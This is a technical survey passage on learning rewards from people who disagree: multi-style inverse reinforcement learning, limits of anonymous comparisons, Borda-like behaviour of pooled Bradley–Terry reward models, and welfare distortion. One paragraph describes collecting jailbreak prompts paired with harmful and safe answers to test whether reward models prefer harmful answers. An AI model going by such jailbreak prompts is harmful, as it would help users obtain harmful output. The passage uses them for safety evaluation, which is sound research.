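In *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020) infer rewards as well as behaviour. Their method, Multi-Style Reward Distillation (MSRD), gives strategy $i$ the reward

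$$R_i(x,a) = R_0(x,a) + \alpha_i\, \tilde{R}_i(x,a)$$

where $R_0$ is a task reward that all strategies share, $\tilde{R}_i$ belongs to strategy $i$ alone, and $\alpha_i$ sets its weight. A penalty keeps $\tilde{R}_i$ small, so whatever the strategies have in common tends to end up in $R_0$.

They tested it on a pendulum balanced on a cart in 20 different ways, and on a one-legged robot that either hops or crawls. The inferred task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one for the pendulum and 0.943 for the robot. A standard method that assumes one reward for everybody reached 0.51 and 0.89, because it mixed up the task with some of the styles. Ten people also taught a robot arm three table tennis strokes by moving it by hand. After half an hour of training on each stroke, the arm hit 83% of the balls.

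The split between task and style depends on the penalty as well as the data. Suppose nine drivers give overtaking a reward of 1 and a tenth gives it −1, with $\alpha_i = 1$ for everyone. The shared reward could be 1, with personal rewards of 0 for the nine and −2 for the tenth, or it could be −1, with personal rewards of 2 and 0. Both splits fit perfectly. Penalizing squared personal rewards would set the shared reward to the average, 0.8. The "task" reward would then favor overtaking only because most of the drivers like it.

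Chen and colleagues assume that demonstrators put completing the task ahead of following their own style. That is reasonable in table tennis, where everyone wants to return the ball. Our two drivers both want to arrive, but they disagree about how much danger to accept on the way, and we have no reason to treat the majority's answer as part of the task.

MSRD also needs a label for each demonstration's strategy. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (Jayanthi, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) removes this requirement. When a new demonstration arrives, the method first tries to reproduce it with a blend of the policies it already has. If the blend isn't close enough, the method trains a new policy on the demonstration and keeps either the blend or the new policy, whichever fits better. It found seven strategies in 100 demonstrations. That number depends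 partly on how close a match the developer requires, so it doesn't show that there were seven kinds of people.

A later method handles demonstrators who differ in style and also make mistakes. In *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) learn a policy from each person's data, then add increasing amounts of random noise to that policy. They assume that performance falls along an S-shaped curve as the noise increases, and fit the shared and personal rewards to that curve. The rewards can then favour behaviour better than anything the person did. Xue et al. report improvements of up to 300% over earlier methods across three robotic tasks, though each task had only two strategies. The data must show who provided each demonstration.

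*Learning From Diverse Experts*, by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), is closer to the setting of speed and safety. Their method, multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning, infers a vector reward for each expert and penalises differences between these vectors, so that the objectives are defined the same way for every expert. In principle, the method can then serve a user whose preferences no demonstrator had, such as one who would rather wait for the passing lane. Another network predicts the preferences behind demonstrations that lack preference annotations. Yang and colleagues report that the method approached expert performance with full annotations and remained competitive when annotations were few or noisy.

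Operators may also share rules rather than rewards. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, infer both the constraints that all experts respect and each expert's own preferences. This suits driving, where both of our drivers stop at red lights whatever their preferences about lorries. A rule is still hard to distinguish from a preference that everyone in the data happens to share.

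### What anonymous comparisons leave out

A demonstration at least ties many decisions to one person. An anonymous comparison is a single decision that can't be linked to any others, so the average preference is impossible to recover from such comparisons.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) assumes that people fall into types, and that each type $u$ has its own reward and follows the Bradley–Terry model. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward of response A minus the reward of response B for type $u$. Anonymous data show how often people choose A over B, which is the average of $\sigma(\Delta_u)$ across the population. But to find the response with the higher average reward, a developer needs the average of $\Delta_u$ itself.

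These two populations have the same win rate but different averages.

| Population | Lead of A over B | A's win rate | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alike | 0.41 for everyone | 60% | 0.41 |
| Strong minority | 0.69 for 90% of people, −10 for the other 10% | 60% | −0.38 |

The first population prefers A on average and the second prefers B, but even unlimited anonymous comparisons of A and B can't distinguish them. The logistic function is almost flat at its ends, so someone whose utility for A is 5 lower than for B already chooses B 99.3% of the time, and doubling that difference hardly changes the data.

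Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can get the ranking right more often than chance. The simplest version of their proof adds indifferent people to a population.

1. Start with a population in which everyone has a lead of 1. The average lead is 1, and A wins 73% of comparisons.
2. Replace 99% of the people with others who are completely indifferent, and multiply the lead of the remaining 1% by 100. The average lead is still 1, but A now wins only 50.5% of comparisons.
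3. Do the same to a population in which everyone has a lead of −1. Its average stays at −1, and A wins 49.5% of comparisons.
4. Dilute both populations further. Both win rates approach 50%, while the averages remain 1 and −1.

For any fixed number of comparisons, enough dilution makes the two datasets almost impossible to tell apart. An algorithm that usually ranked A first for one population would therefore usually rank A first for the other, where that ranking is wrong. The argument holds for any number of responses and for any model in which the chance of choosing A changes continuously with the lead.

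Halpern and colleagues point out an exception, where the chance of choosing A rises in a straight line with the lead. The average win rate would then determine the average lead. The straight line could only hold for a limited range of leads, because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1.

### A second answer from the same person

Suppose A and B each win half of the comparisons, and each person answers the same question twice, independently. If everyone is indifferent, 25% of people choose A both times. If half of them always choose A and the rest always choose B, 50% choose A both times. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to know which two answers came from the same person, but not who that person is.

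Let $J_{AA}$ be the probability that a person chooses A both times and $J_{AB}$ the probability that they choose A and then B. Their sum is A's overall win rate. The variance between people in the probability of choosing A is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] = J_{AA} - (J_{AA} + J_{AB})^2$$

For the two populations with a 60% win rate, $J_{AA}$ is 0.36 when everyone is alike and 0.40 with the strong minority, so the variances are 0 and 0.04. Asking people the same question twice isn't always practical, because they remember their first answer. Shirali and colleagues instead train a model on pairs of answers to different questions, then use it to predict the answers when both questions are the same.

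They use this variance to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The correction also requires the variance of the leads, which they estimate by dividing the first variance by the squared slope of the logistic function at the average lead. In a simulation with three types of people, the correction moved the trained policy closer to the one with the highest average reward.

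The estimate works when people differ moderately, but it can be far too low when a few have very strong preferences. For the strong minority in the table, the estimated variance is about 0.7 and the true variance is about 10.3. The second answer shows that a tenth of people nearly always choose B, but not whether their lead is −5 or −10.

A learner can recover more under stronger assumptions. Halpern and colleagues describe work showing that two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of types, under mild conditions, if each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the responses. In another model, asking people to pick the best of three responses reveals almost as much. The first result relies on each person using the same weights for all their answers, so it would not cover someone who applies one standard to medical questions and another to jokes.

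### Why only unanimous cases count

More information about annotators should help further. Shirali and colleagues consider a very rich dataset, in which one member of every type judges every pair of responses. Given enough of this data, they can train a policy directly on the comparisons and reach the one that maximises average reward, but their method uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

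The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry model. If type $u$ chooses A with probability $p_u$, its odds of choosing A are $p_u/(1-p_u) = e^{\Delta_u}$. Multiplying the odds across all types gives

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose A})}{P(\text{all choose B})} = \prod_u \frac{p_u}{1-p_u} = \exp\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big)$$

The sum of the leads is the number of types times the average lead, which is exactly what the developer needs.

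If three types have leads of 2, 1 and −1.5, all three choose A in 11.7% of cases and all three choose B in 2.6%. A is therefore chosen in 82% of the unanimous cases, which corresponds to a total lead of 1.5 and an average of 0.5. The method discards the other 86% of cases, in which the types disagree. That share grows with the number of types. Ten indifferent types would agree by chance on only one pair in 512.

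Split votes depend on the wrong quantity, which is a reason to learn about a divided population only from the cases where it agrees. For example, the odds that the first two types choose A and the third chooses B, rather than the exact reverse, depend on $2 + 1 - (-1.5) = 4.5$, with the third type's lead subtracted. Populations with the same average lead can differ widely in this number, so a training rule that used split votes would lead to the wrong policy for some of them. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct training rule that reliably reaches the right policy must ignore every split vote. The proof covers rules that judge each pair only through the probabilities given by the policy and the original model.

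They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B, a language model, for three simulated types of people who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Ordinary DPO agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of test pairs, and training on unanimous votes raised this to 71.7%. For reward models, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. To avoid discarding pairs, they sampled new votes for each pair until all three types agreed. This is easy in a simulation, but real annotators would need about seven rounds of voting per pair, given the leads above.

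Developers can use every vote by training a separate reward model for each type of annotator, averaging the models' scores and relabelling the comparisons with the averages. This requires training and storing several models and knowing which type each annotator belongs to. It also averages scores from different people as though they were in the same units.

### Many motives for one action

Even perfect labels and unlimited records of one person don't determine a single reward. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the best policy, and neither does adding $\gamma h(x') - h(x)$ whenever the car moves from state $x$ to state $x'$, for any bounded function $h$. Over a whole trip, these added terms cancel out except for $-h(x_0)$, which depends only on where the trip began.

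Knowing the objectives in advance helps a learner narrow down a driver's preferences. With the original lorry scores, a driver who overtakes at once shows only that their weight on speed, $w$, is at least 0.6. Suppose the same driver later meets a lorry just before a passing lane, where waiting scores (0.8, 0.6), and waits. Then $w$ is at most 0.75. More varied situations would narrow the range further, but repeating the same ones would not.

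This calculation assumes that the driver chooses well and knows the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. A driver who always overtakes might value speed and plan well. The same driver might value slowness and always choose the worst action for it, or might have no goal and follow a fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same action in every state, so more data can't separate them. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because, as they prove, absurd explanations like the last two are close to the simplest ones.

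Mistaken beliefs are a practical problem because they can produce exactly the same behaviour as different values. Suppose two drivers both stay behind a lorry when overtaking would save time worth 10 points to each of them. One thinks there is a 2% chance of a crash and rates a crash at −1,000. The other thinks the chance is 0.5% and rates a crash at −4,000. For both, the expected loss from a crash is 20 points, so they would make the same choice however much time was at stake.

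If the true chance is 0.5%, the first driver's real expected loss is only 5 points, so a car that served this driver's values would overtake. The second driver's is 20, so the car should stay behind. A clone stays behind for both, and an inverse reinforcement learning method that assumes correct beliefs would conclude that the first driver dreads a crash four times as much as this driver really does.

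Attitudes to risk are just as easy to confuse with other motives. A driver who prefers a route that always takes 40 minutes to one that could take 20 or 60 may dislike uncertainty, or may have to be at work in 45 minutes. If the driver's real concern is getting to work on time, but the car learns a general dislike of uncertainty from weekday trips, it will choose badly on Sunday, when the driver has no deadline.

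Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which can't be learned from behaviour. All the methods above make such assumptions. Sheebaelhamd and colleagues assume that experts are on the Pareto front, Chen and colleagues that people put the task before their style, and Xue and colleagues that random noise makes a person's performance worse. These assumptions are sensible, but a developer should check them with evidence other than more of the same recordings. For example, telling the two cautious drivers the true crash rate would quickly distinguish them, because only the first should start to overtake.

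### Putting two people on one scale

Even if we knew every choice two people would make, we couldn't tell which of them cares more. If we multiply all of one person's utilities by 10, or add 10 to all of them, that person makes the same choices, including choices between gambles. This doesn't matter when the car serves one person, but when it has to serve two, the result can depend on numbers that neither person's behaviour determines.

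An unknown constant in a person's utilities matters for any rule that depends on who is worse off. Adding 10 to all of one passenger's utilities makes the other look worse off whatever the car does, so a rule that favors the worst-off person will favor the other passenger's preferences. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine rewards that avoids this problem. The constants cancel out in a weighted sum, but any difference in units remains.

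Suppose two passengers share a car that is again behind a lorry. On a scale from 0 (worst option) to 1 (best), the fast passenger rates overtaking 1, waiting for the passing lane 0.9 and staying behind 0. The cautious passenger rates them 0, 0.2 and 1. Suppose the fast passenger also answers comparisons more consistently, so that fitting Bradley–Terry to each person's answers gives the fast passenger rewards of 3, 2.7 and 0, and the cautious passenger rewards of 0, 0.2 and 1. Three common ways of putting the passengers on one scale lead to three different choices.

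| Scale for each person | Overtake | Wait | Stay behind | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry rewards | 3.0 | 2.9 | 1.0 | Overtake |
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | Wait |
| Worst option 0, all options sum to 1 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.83 | Stay behind |

In the last row, the fast passenger's scores are divided by 1.9 and the cautious passenger's by 1.2. The fast passenger likes two of the options, so each gets a smaller share.

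The Bradley–Terry row treats consistency as strength of feeling, so it is less objective than it may look, even though its units come from data. The fast passenger chooses overtaking over staying behind 95% of the time, while the cautious passenger makes the opposite choice 73% of the time. The fast passenger may care more, or the cautious passenger may have been tired or found the clips hard to judge. The average rewards in the previous sections use the same convention, so they give careful annotators more influence than careless ones with equally strong views.

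Rescaling everyone's ratings to run from 0 to 1 removes this advantage but gives someone who barely minds the outcome as much influence as someone who is terrified. It also makes the result depend on which options are listed. Suppose the developer adds the option of turning back. The fast passenger rates it 0, the same as staying behind, and the cautious passenger rates it −2 on the old scale. After rescaling, the cautious passenger's ratings are 0.67 for overtaking, 0.73 for waiting and 1 for staying behind. The totals for these three options become 1.67, 1.63 and 1, so adding an option that nobody wants makes the car overtake instead of waiting.

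Further evidence can help with the units but doesn't settle them. Halpern and colleagues mention that response times may carry information about how strong people's preferences are, though someone may also answer quickly just to finish the job. Halpern and colleagues also survey guarantees that limit how much total welfare a policy can lose when it learns from comparisons. These guarantees assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the same Bradley–Terry curve describes everyone's answers. Together, these assumptions rule out a small group caring enormously more than everyone else, which is what made the strong minority impossible to detect. The comparisons can't show whether a real population has such a group.

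Some decisions don't need a common scale. If both passengers prefer the nearer of two passing lanes, it gets the higher total under all three conventions. That doesn't help with the original choice, where every change that one passenger would welcome makes the other worse off.

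## What does training on pooled comparisons optimise?

Developers of language models rarely put people's preferences on a common scale before training. They usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, which determines how much each person's judgement counts. When people disagree, the resulting ranking matches that of a voting rule called the Borda count.

### From comparisons to a policy

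As outlined earlier, annotators compare pairs of responses from a language model $\pi_0$, and the developer fits a single Bradley–Terry reward $r$ to all their choices. Further training then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \lambda \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has drifted from the original model, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for drifting. The best policy under this objective is

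$$\pi^\star(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

Small differences in reward can therefore have large effects. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) note in *MixDPO* that a penalty of 0.1 is a common default in DPO. With this penalty, a reward that is 0.1 higher multiplies the odds of one response over another by 2.7, and a reward that is 1 higher multiplies them by about 22,000. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO favours responses in the same order as a separately fitted reward.

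### Why the reward follows the Borda count

Suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons for one prompt and lets every response have its own reward. Let $q(y,z)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers $y$ to $z$, and let $D(z)$ be the share of $z$ among the responses sampled for comparison. Fitting Bradley–Terry then means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,q(y,z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

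At the minimum, a slight change to any one reward leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\sum_z D(z)\, q(y,z) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

The left side is the Borda score of $y$, which is the chance that $y$ beats a randomly drawn alternative, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. The right side depends on $y$ only through $r(y)$ and increases with it, so a response with a higher Borda score gets a higher reward.

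The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, whose voting rule gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who rediscovered it in 1952. All three assumed that a single set of rewards explained the comparisons. Anderson and colleagues stated the result in roughly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved it for language model training on data from people with different preferences. The derivation makes no assumption about how annotators choose, so the result holds even if no annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model.

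In the lorry example, this rule finds a compromise that pooled cloning cannot. Suppose the fast operator puts a weight of 0.9 on speed and the cautious operator a weight of 0.1, and both compare clips according to the Bradley–Terry model. The fast operator values overtaking at 0.9, waiting for the passing lane at 0.6 and staying behind at 0.1. The cautious operator values them at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Waiting beats overtaking in 43% of the fast operator's comparisons and 62% of the cautious operator's, or 52% overall. It also beats staying behind in 52% of comparisons overall, so it gets the highest reward, although it is neither operator's first choice. Pooled comparisons can produce this result because they can include behaviour that nobody demonstrated.

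### Three groups and three summaries

Here the Borda winner also has the highest average value, but that isn't always so. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal-sized groups who want summaries of different lengths. The numbers are each group's rewards.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
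| Borda score | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

Between medium and short, groups A and C each choose medium 73.1% of the time, because it leads by 1, and group B chooses it 4.7% of the time, because it trails by 3. On average, medium wins 50.3% of these comparisons. It also wins 50.3% against long, and short and long each win half of the comparisons between them. These scores leave out comparisons of a summary with itself, which would not change the order.

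Medium has the highest fitted reward even though its true average reward is the lowest. Its fitted reward is 0.013 above short's, while its true average is 0.33 below. With a penalty of 0.1, training on the fitted reward raises the odds of medium over short by about 14%. Training on the true average would instead have multiplied the odds of short over medium by 28.

Small changes to the example can change which option wins. If group C's liking for medium fell from 1 to 0.9, medium would lose. Group A could also make long win without changing its views, by choosing long every time instead of 95% of the time against medium and 98% against short. As Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, Borda voting can give people a reason to misreport their preferences, and annotators who know how the developer will use their answers have the same reason.

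Some developers replace conflicting judgements with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. Halpern and colleagues explain that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the summary example, the majority of a large enough panel would prefer medium to both alternatives, so a lead of 50.3% to 49.7% would appear in the data as unanimous support.

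A response's Borda score depends on how often it wins comparisons, and only slightly on how much it matters to the people who want it. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of value when the chatbot mentions the grants and the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grants then adds an average of 3.2 units per user, but if people always choose what they prefer, responses that mention them lose 80% of comparisons and training discourages them.

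### Why it matters which answers people compared

A response's Borda score depends on the other responses it is compared with, so the developer can change the winner by sampling different responses. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups judge three answers. One group values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average, 5, compared with 4.5 for the first.

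People are almost evenly split between the first two answers, but they prefer the first to the third 57% of the time and the second to the third only 52% of the time. Sampling the third answer more often therefore raises the first answer's reward relative to the second's. If the first two are sampled equally often, the second gets the highest reward when the third makes up 2% of the samples, and the first does when the third makes up 4%. More data would not remove this dependence on sampling, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited amount.

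Near-duplicates can have the same effect. If the model generates ten paraphrases of one answer, and the developer samples each as often as any other response, other responses are compared with that answer ten times as often as with an answer that has only one wording. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. The developer must then decide what makes two responses close.

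Shirali and colleagues also looked for such reversals in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The four options ranged from "very likely" to "not at all likely". Shirali and colleagues estimated the rewards of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from how often each group chose each option. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. The next option up the scale had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third. Moving a fifth of the sampling to different options changed which one had the highest Borda score.

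They found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys, which suggests that the effect doesn't require invented numbers. These results are still weak evidence about language models, because the respondents were describing their own plans, not comparing answers that a model might give to everyone, and because both rankings depend on rewards inferred from a choice model.

### Detecting hidden disagreement

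Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. It includes the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed and their momentary lapses. To detect it, they train a model that predicts a range of values for each response, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, instead of a single reward. The predicted chance that response $a$ beats response $b$ is

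$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $a$'s mean is 2 higher, it wins 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 1, but only 68% when both are 3. A response that gets mixed verdicts against many different opponents will therefore tend to get a large $s$.

The statistic $r^2$ is the share of the total variation in value that comes from differences between responses' mean values. The rest comes from hidden context. In a dataset from Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The value of $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for both together, so the method detected the mixture without labels for the two objectives.

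A developer would need a baseline to interpret such a number. A second version of the model, which predicts probabilities for a fixed list of values, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 for the same three datasets, so a value of 0.53 came from mixed objectives in one version and from a single objective in the other. The statistic also doesn't separate inconsistency in one person's choices from stable disagreement between people, and the two call for different responses.

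The predicted ranges can still be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected jailbreaks (prompts designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot) and paired a harmful answer with a safe one for each. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts, probably because such answers look helpful. They then scored each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted range, a value that the response's true score should almost always exceed. With the second version of their model, this reduced the rate from 32% to 13% without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness. The rule penalises any response on which the data conflict, so it would also penalise good answers to controversial questions.

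### How a fitted reward can reverse a unanimous preference

The Borda result assumes that every response can have its own reward. In that case, a response that everyone ranks above another also gets the higher reward, because anyone who prefers the second response to some alternative also prefers the first to it. Real reward models have to score responses that were not in their training data, so they calculate rewards from features that responses share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of these features, training can fail to give the higher of two rewards to the response that everyone prefers.

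The following example adapts their construction but changes the majority's weights, because the original proof contains an incorrect value, as Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) note in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. Suppose each reply has two features, detail and warmth. For 70% of annotators, a reply's value is its detail plus twice its warmth. The other 30% care only about detail and prefer less of it. Everyone ranks the four replies without errors.

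| Reply | (Detail, warmth) | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 1.07 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.66 |
| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.002 |

Everyone prefers S to R, but the fitted reward ranks R above S. The best fit has weights of 0.41 on detail and 0.24 on warmth, and S can score higher than R only if warmth has the larger weight. The other five comparisons, which all split 70 to 30, largely determine the weights because they involve much bigger differences in the features. R and S are so similar that any moderate weights predict a nearly even split between them, so ranking them correctly would hardly improve the fit.

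In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) compare training on pooled comparisons to spending a limited budget. Disagreement keeps the weights small, because large weights would produce confident predictions that some annotators contradict. Comparisons that are common, or that involve large differences in features, have the most influence on how the limited weight is divided among features.

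Hollender and Kraiczy prove that more flexible reward functions don't guarantee unanimity either. It can still fail with polynomials of any fixed degree, and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more. Their proofs use responses constructed to make a reward function of a given size fail, so they don't show that large reward models fail often. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, linear rewards respect unanimity if the differences between compared responses are spread evenly across all directions and are equal in size. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing comparisons more evenly.

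Nasipuri and colleagues measured how often a linear reward makes such mistakes on real rankings from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. On samples of 500 questions, the fitted Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their own method, which fits a linear reward by directly penalising reversals, reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%. A linear reward on the same features can therefore rank these statements much better than the Bradley–Terry fit does.

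The reported percentages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous, so reversed unanimous preferences made up less than 1% of all pairs. Five people choosing at random would agree on about 6% of pairs, so some of the reversed preferences may have been agreed on by chance. Both methods were also tested on the same rankings used to fit them. A fit with 768 features and 2,000 statements could match those rankings closely without predicting new ones well.

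### How much average welfare can be lost

These examples show that training can choose the wrong response, but not how costly the mistake can be. Distortion measures this cost in the worst case. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it as

$$\text{distortion} = \max_{\text{populations}} \frac{\text{highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve}}{\text{average utility of the trained policy}}$$

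Each person's utility $u$ is assumed to lie between 0 and 1, and each person is assumed to prefer $y$ to $z$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(y)-u(z)))$, where $\beta$ describes how consistently people choose. A distortion of 1 means that training always finds the best policy, while a distortion of 4 means that it can end up with a quarter of the best achievable average utility.

Without a limit on drift, standard training has a distortion of at most

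$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^2$$

For large $\beta$, its distortion is at least about $\beta$. If each person gives only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below the expression inside the brackets, which is about $\beta/2$. The table converts these bounds into shares of the best possible average utility.

| $\beta$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Share that standard training guarantees | Limit on what any method can guarantee |
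|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | at least 58% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | at least 16% | 39% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | at least 4% | 20% |

Some populations produce comparisons that look like coin tosses, and this limits how well any method can do. For example, suppose that $\beta = 5$ and that 1% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. Everyone else values the special response at 0 and each of the others at about 0.004. Every response then wins half of its comparisons, but the special one has an average utility of 0.01, about two and a half times that of the others. If there are many responses, a method that uses only these results will rarely pick the special one.

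A limit on drift can make the losses much larger. Suppose $\beta = 10$ and almost everyone values responses $a$, $b$ and $c$ at 0.1, 0 and 1, while one person in 5,000 values only $b$, at 1. Nearly all comparisons are between $c$ and either $a$ or $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ almost always lose, but $b$ wins 2.5 times in 10,000 and $a$ only 2.2 times, because the one person in 5,000 almost always chooses $b$ over $c$. The fitted reward therefore ranks $b$ above $a$. If the original model almost never produces $c$, and the limit on drift prevents training from changing that, the policy will move from $a$ to $b$. Its average utility will then be about 500 times lower than if it produced $a$.

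Gölz and colleagues prove that, in general, this distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and that it can be unlimited if the developer's choice of one response in a pair depends on the other. However, the example works only if $c$ appears in comparisons over 20,000 times as often as $a$ or $b$, although the original model almost never produces $c$. Developers often sample comparisons from the model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case.

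Their results also apply to leaderboards that rank language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. On Chatbot Arena, for instance, the top model may not be the one that users value most on average. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, so its choice of opponents can affect the ranking.

### When the Borda ranking is reasonable

The fitted reward can rank responses by average utility even when people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does so if people's deviations from the average are independent and equally spread for every response, under a mild condition on their distribution. Such deviations are plausible when annotators share a standard and apply it with random error. In the summaries example, the deviations are not equally spread, because everyone gives the medium summary the same value while opinions of the short and long ones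 vary widely.

Their $r^2$ of 0.89 for helpfulness suggests that hidden context was modest when annotators judged by one criterion, at least according to that version of the model. People may also disagree because they have no settled opinion, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue. It would be better to give these people's answers less influence than strong, stable preferences, but averaging them out as errors does little harm.

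Borda can also be defended where it differs from the average. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. The medium summary gives every group a reward of 1, while the long one gives two groups 0, so someone concerned about the worst-off group would also choose medium. The averages depend on the Bradley–Terry scale, which treats consistent choices as strong preferences. Borda also gives less weight to extreme preferences, which helps if a small group wants something dangerous but hurts the students who need Pell Grants. Critics object that it rewards bland answers, and a person who asks for a detailed summary may well agree.

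A policy can be broadly acceptable overall and still give poor results for small groups. Imai and colleagues trained a small language model with DPO on two datasets that record annotators' backgrounds, PRISM and Community Alignment. For each comparison, they measured how much more probable the trained model made the preferred response than the rejected one. This margin tended to be smaller than average for the education groups with the fewest comparisons. Each test used only 425 comparisons, so the results for the smallest groups are uncertain.

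Their alternative to DPO lets the strength of preference vary randomly between comparisons, and it raised the average margin across groups on PRISM. Margins can grow just because training moves a model further from its starting point, so this increase is not clear evidence that the groups got better answers. A small margin also doesn't show that the majority outvoted a group, since the group's own members may disagree or answer inconsistently. The held-out test described earlier for single operators would help here, with the pooled model as the baseline.

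## Which compromise should a shared policy aim for?

Some things have to be the same for everyone, such as a bus route or the answers of a chatbot that doesn't know who is asking. Shirali and colleagues also include cases where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

Suppose a bus company must choose one of three routes to the next town, and its passengers form three groups of equal size. The table gives invented values for each route, on a scale where 0 is the value of having no bus.

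| | Motorway | Valley road | Coast road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Shoppers | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Tourists | 8 | 3 | 9 |

Choices alone can't show that a 7 for shoppers means as much as a 7 for tourists, but assume for now that it does.

### Pareto optimality leaves the weights open

Each route is one group's favourite, so no route dominates another. The company can also pick a route at random each day, which gives every group the average of its values for the routes in the draw.

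Random draws of this kind are the reason that weighted sums appear so often in this subject. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves the general result for two people who share a machine. If the machine can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it, the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex polygon. At any point on the Pareto front, some straight line touches the polygon without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives two weights, and the policy at that point maximises

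$$w_1\,\mathbb{E}[U_1] + w_2\,\mathbb{E}[U_2], \qquad w_1, w_2 \ge 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

With three groups, a plane replaces the line. In the bus example, weighting commuters, shoppers and tourists in the ratio 21 : 32 : 30 gives all three routes the same weighted total. Every lottery over the routes therefore maximises this total, so any lottery the company chooses is Pareto optimal.

Every point on the Pareto front is optimal under some set of weights, but the company still has to decide which weights to use. Critch points out that even a policy that serves one person and ignores the other counts as Pareto optimal.

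### Harsanyi's theorem and its critics

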